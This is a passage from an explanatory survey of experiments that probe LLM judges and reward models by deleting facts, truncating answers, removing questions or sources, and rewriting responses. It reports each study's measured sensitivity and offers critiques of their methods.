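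A credit of zero accurately describes the judge's behavior, but it is poor evidence of the passage's importance, since Fox and colleagues had graded half of the omitted facts critical. Restatement traces, where the note still mentions the deleted fact elsewhere, are an exception. A deleted sentence about an allergy, for example, may have added little, so even a perfect evaluator might give it no credit. Fox and colleagues object that the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading, where a doctor checking the allergy list would miss it.

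If a developer used these grades as rewards, a language model would lose reward for most false statements but rarely for omissions, so training would favour shorter and safer answers.

### Listing the facts first

Fox and colleagues recovered much of the loss by replacing the open question "Is anything missing?" with many closed ones. In their pipeline, a model first lists the important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. The judge then checks whether the note contains each fact. If the list includes a penicillin allergy, for example, the judge can look for that allergy in the note, and failing to find it is evidence that the note is incomplete.

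To see which part of this procedure helped, they tried several versions on 131 omissions that they had set aside.

| What the judge does | $D$ on omissions |
|---|---|
| Gives one overall score | 0.570 |
| Gives one overall score with the list of facts in its prompt | 0.634 |
| Gives one overall score after extended reasoning | 0.670 |
| Gives one overall score with both the list and extended reasoning | 0.699 |
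| Decides whether each fact is present | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. Even with the list, a judge giving overall scores used only four different values for all 198 notes in this test. Extended reasoning also helped. The eight designs ran without it, so their results understate what a judge with more computation can do. But reasoning improved performance on additions and alterations too, and restatement traces stayed near 0.5.

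The pipeline and the method that created the test both begin by listing facts from the transcript, so the pipeline may be especially good at finding the kind of gap that the researchers made. Fox and colleagues respond that a simpler fact-checking recipe, with its own prompts and lists, reached 0.801 on the same pairs. They also showed a physician ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, without revealing which judgment came from which. The physician agreed with the pipeline every time, but was one of the study's authors. No outside clinician has confirmed that the missing facts made the notes deficient.

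Scoring a note by the share of listed facts it contains gives every fact equal credit. The pipeline checked about 38 facts per note, so losing one lowers the score by about 0.026, whether the fact is an allergy or a passing remark. The importance of each fact has to be assessed separately. Fox and colleagues had a model grade every fact as critical, supporting or peripheral before the judge saw the note, and flagged a note if any critical fact was absent. This rule caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that told the judge to list and check the facts itself, with extended reasoning, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

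The rule based on critical facts gave different results on notes from commercial scribes. It flagged 51.7% of those with a confirmed omission but also 22.4% of those in which reviewers had found no fault, probably because real notes leave out more facts in general. The pipeline is also weak on additions and alterations, where its share of facts present gave a $D$ of only 0.661, since an invented symptom, for example, doesn't remove any of the listed facts.

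### Answers cut off by a length limit

Answers more often lose information through truncation. Developers cap the number of tokens a model may write, and an answer that reaches the cap is cut off, even mid-sentence.

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, studied an AI coach that reads a dental hygiene student's account of a case and writes feedback of up to 1,536 tokens. Five judges scored the feedback from 0 to 1. The table compares 35 truncated responses with 365 complete ones from the same two versions of the coach.

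| Judge | Completeness, truncated | Completeness, complete | Instruction following, truncated | Instruction following, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.800 | 0.854 | 0.636 | 0.816 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.914 | 0.947 | 0.693 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.892 | 0.939 | 0.629 | 0.992 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.829 | 0.846 | 0.271 | 0.955 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.807 | 0.781 | 0.714 | 0.991 |

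GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated responses slightly higher on completeness, 0.807 against 0.781. DeShong and colleagues treat this as a failure of the judge, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the judge overlooks missing content. In nearly all the truncated responses, the coach had finished its feedback and then continued with repeated, unrelated or invented text until it hit the limit, so the cutoff may not have removed any clinical points. The judges also checked whether the feedback covered the key points in a reference answer, and extra text does not remove any of those points. With only 35 truncated responses, the 0.026 difference could also be due to chance.

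The judges' scores for instruction following fell much further, and four of the five also gave much lower scores for relevance. The experiment therefore shows that judges penalise unwanted text, which fits Fox and colleagues' results for additions.

Judges in other experiments rarely accepted truncated answers. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) asked language models short factual questions and limited each response to 100 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 often used up the limit on reasoning and never reached its final answer. A judge with the correct answer in its prompt then decided whether each response was consistent with that answer. An expert reviewed 100 randomly chosen judgements and found that only 0.90% of the inconsistent responses had passed as consistent. The truncated responses that did pass had usually mentioned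 the correct answer as a possibility just before they were cut off. Rorseth and colleagues do not report how many truncated responses the expert saw, so the error rate for those alone is unknown.

### Reference answer, rubric or task

A reference answer does not guarantee that a judge will notice what is missing. The judge in the experiment by Rorseth and colleagues had one, which might explain its success. But the judges in *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) also had reference answers, to trivia questions, and they failed to mark many partial answers incorrect. For example, when asked for the five Tudor monarchs, an under-specified answer gave "Edward" and "Mary" without their numbers. GPT-4 Turbo marked 33.9% of such answers incorrect and Llama-3 70B marked 23.3%, although both caught over 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. These are older models,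 and a stricter reader might object more to "Edward" than a typical one would. The judges of clinical notes also had a reference, the full transcript, which contained every omitted fact.

A second possibility is the rubric (the written grading instructions). Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, used a judge that gave 0 for an incorrect answer, 1 for a partially correct or incomplete one, and 2 for a correct and complete one. Their length limits cut off 65% of answers to general multiple-choice questions and 57% of answers to medical ones. They report that the judge typically gave truncated answers 0 or 1, often even when the model had identified the right option.

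A judge that gives a truncated answer a 1 is grading the text shown according to the rubric. The score misleads researchers who read it as a measure of what the model knew, which is the mistake Garg and Sagtani wanted to correct.

Their other figures suggest that the judge was less strict than this. Averaged over four models, 65.5% of the medical answers received full marks. If 57% of these answers were truncated, then at least 39% of the truncated ones must have received full marks, even if every complete answer did too. This may be partly because most of the truncated answers were cut off after the choice had been stated. A program could find the chosen letter in at least 94.8% of each model's medical answers.

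*RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark of how well models remember facts about users, classifies by hand the errors of two judges that could call an answer incomplete. Of 77 errors by POLLUX, 19 were calling a correct answer incomplete and none were calling an incomplete answer correct. Of 96 errors by DeepSeek-R1, 9 were the first kind and 3 were the second. These counts cover only errors, so they don't show how often either judge caught an incomplete answer. They do suggest that a rubric with a category for incomplete answers can make a judge call answers incomplete too readily, as the completeness instruction did in the clinical notes.

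The task seems to explain more of the difference in results than the reference or the rubric does. A short factual question has one answer, so the judge of a truncated response has to look for one thing. A clinical note could be missing any of dozens of facts, so its judge has many things to look for. The fact-by-fact pipeline supports this explanation, because it split the harder task into many easy ones and improved detection on the same notes. The trivia judges also had one answer to look for, but the under-specified answers lacked a detail of it, and the judges accepted near matches.

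### Edits that change a claim

A judge that overlooks a deletion might be insensitive to changes in general. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested this with scientific claims. Seven judges had to decide whether a claim went further than its evidence allowed, before and after a small edit. Two numbers describe each judge:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{harmless edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{edit that changes the claim})$$

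$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ is its sensitivity. Neither means much alone, because a judge can get an $S$ of 1 by giving every text the same verdict, or an $R$ of 1 by changing its verdict after any edit. In both cases the other score is 0.

Language models wrote the edits, but three people decided which edits made a claim go further. The judges gave graded scores, and Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off for each judge that kept $S$ at 0.90 or higher. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed it on 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the edits that mattered, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, on 9.3%.

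| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Strengthening a quantifier ("some" to "all") | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another domain | 44.5% |
| Removing a condition | 37.9% |
| Turning one observation into a general rule | 35.8% |
| Widening the population | 29.9% |
| Adding an intensifier ("substantially") | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge ("may") | 21.0% |
| Harmless reordering | 8.4% |
| Harmless change of register | 5.3% |
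| Harmless change of format | 2.9% |

Two of these edits are deletions, one of a condition and the other of a hedge. In the claim "In a warm kitchen, dough may double in size within an hour," the condition is "in a warm kitchen" and the hedge is "may". The judges missed most edits of both kinds, but they also missed most of the added intensifiers, so deletions are not the only edits they overlook. Fox and colleagues' judges caught additions easily, probably because an unsupported medical fact is much easier to notice than the word "substantially".

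Someone using such a judge to explain a response can treat a large drop in its grade as reasonable evidence that a passage was important, but can infer little from the absence of a drop. For example, suppose that half of a set of edits change the claim. At the average rates above, there is an 85% chance that an edit changed the claim if the verdict changed, and still a 42% chance if it didn't.

The 31.9% may understate what the judges detected, because a score can fall without crossing the cut-off. Attribution would normally use the score itself. But small changes in the score would be harder to tell apart from noise, and these experiments do not measure how large the noise is.

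### Controls with a known right answer

Researchers can test a judge on answers that are obviously right or wrong before trusting it with subtler ones. Thakur and colleagues gave their judges dummy answers to trivia questions. In one test, every answer was copied from a reference answer and therefore correct. In the others, every answer was wrong because it was either the same word each time, such as "Yes", or a repeat of the question.

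Judges have sometimes marked near-empty answers correct. Several failed, including Llama-2 70B, which had agreed fairly well with people about real answers. Thakur and colleagues suggest that a judge given an irrelevant answer may mistakenly grade the reference answer instead. If so, a heavily shortened response could get a high grade for text it does not contain.

The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, but the control is easy to repeat with any judge. It also provides a measured baseline for attribution. If a judge gives dummy answers an average of 4 out of 10, a fragment that scores 4 should get no credit.

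*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes open-source software from the RAND Corporation for building larger sets of tests. A language model rewrites responses from an existing benchmark in ways that should or should not affect the grade. In a label flip, the new version breaks the rubric but keeps the topic and structure, so the verdict should reverse. Other versions change the spacing, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter with the same facts, and the grade should stay the same. The software also submits unchanged copies to check whether the judge gives the same grade each time. A second model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject each one before it goes to the judge.

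These tests covered four judges and several benchmarks. On FORTRESS, which concerns dangerous requests, the judges gave the expected verdict for 50% of label flips and 57.5% of paraphrases. On a set of student essays, they gave the expected score for 35% to 52.5% of the versions with different spacing and 60% of the paraphrases. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in formatting disturb judges more than changes in meaning do.

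The unchanged essays cast doubt on this conclusion because they passed only 37.5% of the time, about as often as the reformatted ones. Most of the failures may therefore come from judges that give unstable scores on a six-point scale. The tests were also small, with ten responses each for most benchmarks. If a judge passes five out of ten, its true pass rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%.

None of these tests removes a fact and leaves the rest unchanged. The shortened versions are supposed to keep every fact, and a label flip can add or change text as well as delete it. A researcher could build a deletion test with the same software by naming one fact, removing every mention of it, and asking a different model and then a person to confirm that it is gone. Fox and colleagues' experience suggests that many attempts would fail this check.

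The test would also need a harmless deletion of similar length for comparison, which can be hard to choose. Chen and colleagues tried to use padding as a harmless edit, but their model kept inserting phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. After they filtered out these phrases, their three annotators still disagreed about whether the padding changed the sentence's claim, and they dropped the padding edit from the study.

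## Removing the question, the source or a reasoning step

Fox and colleagues removed facts from a note and left the judge with the full transcript. Researchers also do the reverse: they keep the whole answer and remove the question or source it should match. If the score doesn't change, the evaluator did not need the removed part to score those answers. That part may still matter to how good the answers are, and the evaluator may still use it when it is there.

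### Maths solutions without their questions

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) rescored maths solutions after altering the question or the steps. Their reward models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so the scores contain no arbitrary constant.

An example question is "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?", and its solution is "The 4 trays hold 4 × 12 = 48 rolls. The baker sells 30, so 48 − 30 = 18 are left. Answer: 18."

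| Alteration | What the reward model receives |
|---|---|
| Question removed | The full solution alone |
| First half of the steps removed | The question, then "The baker sells 30, so 48 − 30 = 18 are left. Answer: 18." |
| Last half of the steps removed | The question, then "The 4 trays hold 4 × 12 = 48 rolls." |
| All steps removed | The question, then "Answer: 18" |
| Numbers changed | The question with random numbers, such as 7 trays of 25 rolls, then the full solution |
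| Question swapped | The question from a different problem, then the full solution |

Xu and colleagues used a small language model to generate 32 solutions to each problem and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model to score them. They took the score of the last step as the score of the solution. For each alteration, they measured the absolute error $|r - r^*|$, where $r$ is the original score and $r^*$ is the score after the alteration.

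Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Removing the last half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half. Swapping the question changed the scores more than removing it, and changing its numbers changed them more still. Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters little and that reward models mainly measure whether a solution is internally consistent.

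The results for swapped questions and changed numbers count against the first part of this conclusion, because a reward model that ignored the question would give a solution the same score whatever question came before it. The changes in score were also often justified. For example, 18 is the wrong answer if there are 7 trays of 25 rolls. A good evaluator should produce a large absolute error in that case, because the correct score has changed.

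Another explanation for the small effect of removing the question is that solutions often restate it. The solution above mentions the trays, the number of rolls on each and the number sold, so a reader could reconstruct most of the question. But the reader could no longer notice a misreading. For example, a solution that starts with "The 4 trays hold 4 × 10 = 40 rolls" is wrong, but a reader would need the question to see the error. Researchers could test this explanation by separating solutions based on a misreading from those with a calculation error. If this explanation is correct, removing the question should raise the scores of the first group and barely affect the second.

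### Small errors and changed rankings

The ranking of solutions can also change even when the average error is small. Suppose two solutions score 0.90 and 0.88 with the question, and 0.87 and 0.89 without it. The average error is 0.02, but the order has reversed. If both scores had fallen by 0.30 instead, the average error would be 15 times as large, but the order would stay the same.

Xu and colleagues found that removing the question preserved the candidates' ranking better than their other alterations did. They also used the scores from the altered inputs for best-of-N sampling. The table shows average accuracy on four maths benchmarks. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the solutions for the first column, and a much weaker Llama model wrote those for the other two. The outcome reward model was trained only on whether whole solutions were correct.

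| Input to the reward model | Skywork process reward model, best of 16 | Llama outcome reward model, best of 8 | Llama process reward model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 64.4% | 24.8% | 24.8% |
| Full question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Question removed | 66.1% | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5% | 32.2% | 30.8% |
| Last half of steps removed | 64.6% | 32.6% | 29.7% |
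| Question swapped | 65.4% | 24.0% | 23.2% |

In the first column, selection with the full input added just 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose. Removing the question reduced that gain by only 0.4 points, which Xu and colleagues cite as support for their conclusion. The results for the Llama outcome reward model are more informative because selection with the full input added 10.4 points. Removing the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points, the same as removing the first half of the solution and slightly more than removing the last half. With a swapped question, selection no longer helped.

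*Poolwise* (2026) found that the question mattered much more. It scored responses after their own prompt, after another response's prompt, and after a generic prompt. Whether a response followed its own prompt affected the score 4 to 18 times as much as the choice of response did. The choice of wrong prompt also mattered, about as much as the choice of response. The arbitrary constant could explain the differences between wrong prompts, but not the effect of a response following its own prompt, because the constant doesn't depend on whether the prompt and response belong together.

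### Necessary and idle steps

Xu and colleagues removed half the steps at once, whatever they contained. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) compares deleting single steps that an argument needs with deleting steps it can do without. The step "The 4 trays hold 4 × 12 = 48 rolls" is needed, for example, because the next step uses the 48. A remark such as "Now we can work out how many are left" is not needed, and Zheng calls its deletion inert. Both kinds of deletion leave the final answer in place.

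Necessary steps might tend to be longer than idle ones or come at different points in a solution, so Zheng paired each deletion of a necessary step with a deletion of an idle one. Zheng used 200 pairs from each of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500. The two problems in a pair had similar difficulty, judged by how many sampled solutions to each were correct. Zheng aimed for deleted steps that were no more than one position apart and within 30% of each other in length, and used the nearest match of similar difficulty when no pair met those limits.

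Seven evaluators scored the solutions before and after each deletion. Five were process reward models, and two were ordinary reward models that Zheng adapted by running them on prefixes. The score of a solution was the product of its step scores, and the result for each evaluator and benchmark was

$$\Delta = P(\text{score rises} \mid \text{necessary deletion}) - P(\text{score rises} \mid \text{idle deletion})$$

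This difference was negative in all 14 combinations, from −0.09 to −0.41, and every 95% confidence interval was below zero. The evaluators therefore raised a solution's score less often when it lost a necessary step than when it lost an idle one. The difference alone doesn't show whether necessary deletions usually lowered the score, because −0.41 could come from rates of 10% and 51% or 50% and 91%.

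One possible explanation is that idle steps had lower scores to begin with. Removing a low score from a product raises the product more than removing a high score does, even if the evaluator doesn't detect a gap in the argument. Zheng therefore matched the deletions again, this time by the score of the deleted step. All 14 differences were still negative, although one interval now included zero.

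The main limitation, which Zheng acknowledges, is that in 399 of the 400 pairs the two solutions answered different questions. They may therefore differ in total length or in other ways that affect how an evaluator responds to a deletion. For this reason, Zheng describes the result as an association, not as proof that necessity caused the difference. A stronger test would delete a necessary step and an idle step of similar length from the same solution.

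### Combining the step scores

The effect of deleting a step also depends on the rule that combines the step scores into a single number. Zheng gives the example of a solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The table extends this example to two more rules and a second deletion, assuming that the other steps' scores don't change. The geometric mean adjusts the product for the number of steps by taking its fourth root before the deletion and its cube root after.

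| Rule | All four steps | Without the 0.7 step | Without the first 0.9 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.454 | 0.648 | 0.504 |
| Geometric mean | 0.821 | 0.865 | 0.796 |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The product rises after either deletion, because multiplying by a number below 1 always makes it smaller. The geometric mean rises only if the deleted step scored below the geometric mean of the whole solution. In practice, the evaluator rescores the remaining steps, and the full change in the logarithm of the product is

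$$\Delta \log P = -\log s_k + \sum_{t \neq k} \big(\log s'_t - \log s_t\big)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of the deleted step, and $s_t$ and $s'_t$ are the scores of another step before and after the deletion. The first term is a bonus for having fewer steps, and the sum reflects how shortening the solution changes the evaluator's scores for the remaining steps.

These two terms can cancel. Suppose that deleting the 0.7 step makes the evaluator lower the last step's score from 0.9 to 0.63. The product is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.454, the same as before. Someone who looked only at the combined score would conclude that the deleted step did not affect how the evaluator scored the rest, although deleting it lowered the last step's score by 30%.

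Zheng tested how much the rule for combining step scores affects selection, using sets of 32 solutions to the same problem. In each set, Zheng replaced one solution with a copy of another with one step deleted. The selected solution changed more often with the product than with the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The gap ranged from 0.7 points for a Qwen process reward model on GSM8K to 26.7 points for the smaller of the two adapted reward models, and in three combinations it could have been due to chance. The selected solution also changed more often with the product than with the minimum, by 10.1 points, and than with the last step's score, by 12.7 points.

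Adding the copy could also have changed the selection by displacing the solution a rule had originally chosen. Zheng repeated the comparison without the cases where this happened, which left 96% of the data. The average gap was 9.9 points, and whenever the selection changed, it changed to the solution with the missing step.

A solution with a missing step can still have the right answer, so these changes don't necessarily reduce accuracy. On unaltered solutions to 500 problems from each benchmark, the Qwen model chose correct answers 447 times on GSM8K with either rule. On MATH-500, it did so 372 times with the product and 369 times with the geometric mean. In 200 cases where the two rules had picked different solutions after a deletion, most human raters preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 cases and the product's choice in one, and most had no preference in 84. Zheng chose these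 cases because the rules disagreed, so they don't show how often the problem would arise in normal use.

### Hiding a judge's source or reference

LLM judges often need material that the answer doesn't contain. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a system was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house, and it answered that its passages did not contain enough information. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it. When the judge was also given the passages, its output noted that one of them included a price range per square foot.

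Kumar and colleagues kept the judge the same and varied what it saw. In one experiment, three judges decided whether a source document supported each of 1,100 claims. Their scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims flagged and the share of supported claims accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Access to the document made far more difference than the choice of judge, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

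Giving a judge more material did not always make it more accurate. The next table shows one judge's balanced accuracy on news summaries and on answers to factual questions. The source was the news article or a passage with the relevant facts, and the reference was a correct summary or answer.

| Material shown to the judge | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
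| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.903 |

Giving the judge the reference as well as the source hurt its performance on summaries but improved it on questions. On summaries, the share of correct sentences it marked as errors rose from 31% to 70%. A news article can have many good summaries, and the judge seems to have treated correct sentences as errors when the reference did not mention them. A factual question has one right answer, so an answer that contradicts the reference is probably wrong.

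Removing the question from the factual task even improved the verdicts of a judge with no source. Its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145, and it flagged 20% of correct answers, down from 54%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer, which was often wrong, and then to reject answers that differed from it. They can't be sure, because the two prompts were also worded differently. But the question is clearly relevant to quality here, since whether an answer such as "1912" is correct depends on what was asked.

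They also found that a judge performed almost as well with a small part of the source as with all of it. When it saw only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When it saw everything except those sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. The rest of the source contributed little to checking these claims, but a different answer about the same source could make different sentences essential.

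### Agreement without a model answer

Researchers sometimes measure the effect of removing material by how much judges agree with each other. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges mark 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. The judges normally saw the question, the answer, the official grading regulation and a model answer. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

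| Material | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Everything, LLM judges | 0.77 |
| No grading regulation, LLM judges | 0.57 |
| No model answer, LLM judges | 0.47 |
| Everything, human examiners | 0.36 |

Both documents made the judges' marks more consistent, at least on this small set of answers, but consistent marks are not necessarily correct. The three human examiners agreed with each other less than the judges did, mainly because of three answers that reached the right conclusion without citing a decisive section of the law. One examiner gave these answers 1 or 2 marks out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. The regulation did not establish which marks were right. Without these answers, agreement was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the judges.

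Agreement between judges can also stay the same when a change affects all of them equally. If removing the regulation raised every judge's marks by two, their agreement could remain at 0.77. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Pro's average mark rose by 0.87 without the regulation, and that one mark changed by 3.5 without the model answer.

### A record with a missing link

In most of these experiments, the question and the source were either present or absent, but real material is often incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to check whether an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had already replaced. The judges saw the title, date and abstract of both standards, and sometimes a line from an incomplete record of replacements.

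Shah and colleagues chose 48 standards that had been replaced and removed the links for 24 of them from the record, so the record now described those 24 as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 outdated citations each judge caught.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and damaged record | Damaged record with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
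| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the damaged record than with no record. The result was similar for a second random choice of 24 links, half of them the same, where Gemini's count fell from 22 to 4. The judges usually passed the outdated citations without comment. The false phrase "in force" was not the only cause, because the judges also missed outdated citations when the record stated only that no replacement was recorded, which was true. With that wording, Gemini caught 6 and GPT-5.5 caught 10.

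With the warning, three of the judges again caught most of the errors they had missed with the damaged record, but their false alarms also returned. Some standards in the test had been updated without being replaced, so citing them was correct. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 such citations when it saw only the texts, none when it also saw the damaged record, and 8 again when the warning was added. It seems to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing both.

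GPT-5.5's results also show that simply removing a record can understate its influence on a judge's verdicts. GPT-5.5 caught all 48 outdated citations with a correct record and 46 with no record, but a wrong record strongly affected its verdicts. It could find the replacements in the texts without a record, but often failed to do so when a wrong record seemed to give the answer.

The Llama outcome reward model responded similarly to the maths questions, losing some of its accuracy without the question and all of its benefit with a wrong one. But a wrong question changes which solutions are correct, so lower scores may be justified. Shah and colleagues changed only the record, and the old standards were still out of date, so the judges were wrong to miss those citations. These errors show that the judges depended on the record, which removing it altogether had not shown.

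## Rewriting or regenerating a passage instead of deleting it

Researchers can replace a passage with fluent text instead of deleting it, which avoids leaving a gap. In the bread response, "It gives off carbon dioxide" could become "It gives off a gas". The later mention of "the gas" would still make sense, and the response would lose only the gas's name. Marginalising did something similar for single words, but newer studies use language models to replace whole sentences or rewrite whole responses.

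Fluent replacements introduce their own errors. The language model may change more than the researcher asked for, and a reward model's score may change with the wording even when the meaning stays the same. The result also depends on which replacement the language model happens to write.

### Rewriting a response twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, measure how strongly a reward model responds to an attribute such as length, helpfulness or positive sentiment. The simplest method is to compare the average scores of responses with and without the attribute. But if the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, this comparison measures the effect of typos as well as sentiment. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

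$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y(1)) - r(x, y(0))\big]$$

where $y(1)$ and $y(0)$ are versions of the same response that differ only in having or lacking the attribute. A dataset contains just one of the two, so GPT-4o writes the other. The researchers tell it to change nothing else, but it also corrects typos and tidies the formatting. A comparison of the original with the rewrite therefore includes the effect of this tidying.

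RATE corrects for this by asking GPT-4o to rewrite the rewrite, restoring the attribute, and then comparing the two rewrites. Write $\text{Re}(y, w)$ for a rewrite of $y$ that has the attribute if $w = 1$ and lacks it if $w = 0$. For a response that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$\delta = r\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - r\big(x, \text{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

For a response that starts without it, GPT-4o adds the attribute first and then removes it. RATE averages these differences over the dataset.

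Suppose a response with the attribute scores 3.0, a rewrite that removes the attribute scores 2.5, and a second rewrite that restores it scores 3.4. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.5. But the restored version has the same attribute as the original and scores 0.4 more, which suggests that rewriting itself adds 0.4. The first rewrite's score would then also be 0.4 too high, and should have been 2.1. The corrected effect is 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9, which is also the difference between the two rewrites.

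### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested RATE on film reviews by estimating how much starting with a vowel, which should hardly matter, affects the score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One of these scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to start with a vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. RATE instead compares the two rewrites, which correctly suggests no effect. Across the dataset, adding more typos pushed the simple comparison and the single-rewrite estimate further below zero, but RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

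A second test measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. This effect should also be near zero. The researchers selected reviews so that positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As they did so, the estimate from the simple comparison changed a great deal. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. The second rewrite therefore made much less difference than it did with typos.

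On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' apparent preference for long responses may be mainly an artefact of simple comparisons. This is hard to reconcile with Fein and colleagues' finding of length-related biases in five high-quality reward models. Whether a length bias appears may depend on how an experiment makes responses longer.

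### When the correction fails

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is right on average if two assumptions hold. The first is that the unintended changes follow the same distribution in both directions, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The second is that these changes add to the score independently of the attribute. They do not claim that these assumptions always hold.

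The scores themselves can't show whether the assumptions hold. Three different accounts of what rewriting does would all produce the scores 3.0, 2.5 and 3.4:

| What rewriting does | True score without the attribute | True effect | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.4 the first time and nothing more the second time | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Adds 0.2 each time | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
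| Adds 0.4 only when restoring the attribute | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

RATE's estimate is correct in the first row. In the second row, each rewrite polishes the text further, so the two rewrites are not equally polished. The third row could occur if GPT-4o added a useful fact while restoring a helpful tone. In that case, the single-rewrite estimate is correct and RATE overstates the effect.

Reber and colleagues' examples include successes and failures. In one, the original response asked the user to clarify what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o was told to make the response more positive but explained the service instead, and the score rose from 0.077 to 0.108. Rewriting the explanation to be negative again lowered the score to 0.094. RATE compares the two rewrites, which are both explanations, so it removes the effect of answering the question and reduces the estimate from 0.031 to 0.014.

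Another response listed what a criminal justice degree "is able to" do. The negative version changed this to "unable to", and the score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. When GPT-4o reversed the change, the score rose to 0.109. The effect is about 0.07 whether the negative version is compared with the original or with the reversed version, but neither comparison can separate the change in sentiment from the change in the claim.

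Some attributes also make no sense for some texts. GPT-4o added the phrases "annoyingly the same size" and "frustratingly square" to a neutral question about folding clothes when it rewrote the question's sentiment twice. The rewrite instruction also helps define the attribute, so asking for a more helpful response measures something different from asking for a more helpful response with additional information.

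RATE averages over many responses, so its result describes the evaluator. The difference for a single response also depends on how its two rewrites are worded, so it is a poor measure of what one passage contributed.

### Why a fluent rewrite needs a control

Reward models can change their preferences even when a rewrite keeps the meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on response pairs from RewardBench, altered in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. Accuracy fell by about 8 to 16 percentage points when a language model paraphrased the prompt and both responses, but by no more than about 4 points when the researchers deleted one random word from the prompt and one from each response.

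A fluent rewrite can therefore disturb a reward model more than a small deletion. The comparison is uneven, because a paraphrase changes many words. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't guarantee that the paraphrases kept the exact meaning. A paraphrase might also remove a stylistic difference that people had good reason to care about.

Their test of answer formats is harder to dismiss. In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping these formats reduced one reward model's accuracy from 95% to 73%, although the solutions were otherwise the same. Some alterations that hardly affected accuracy still changed the raw scores substantially, which matters for attribution because attribution uses the scores themselves.

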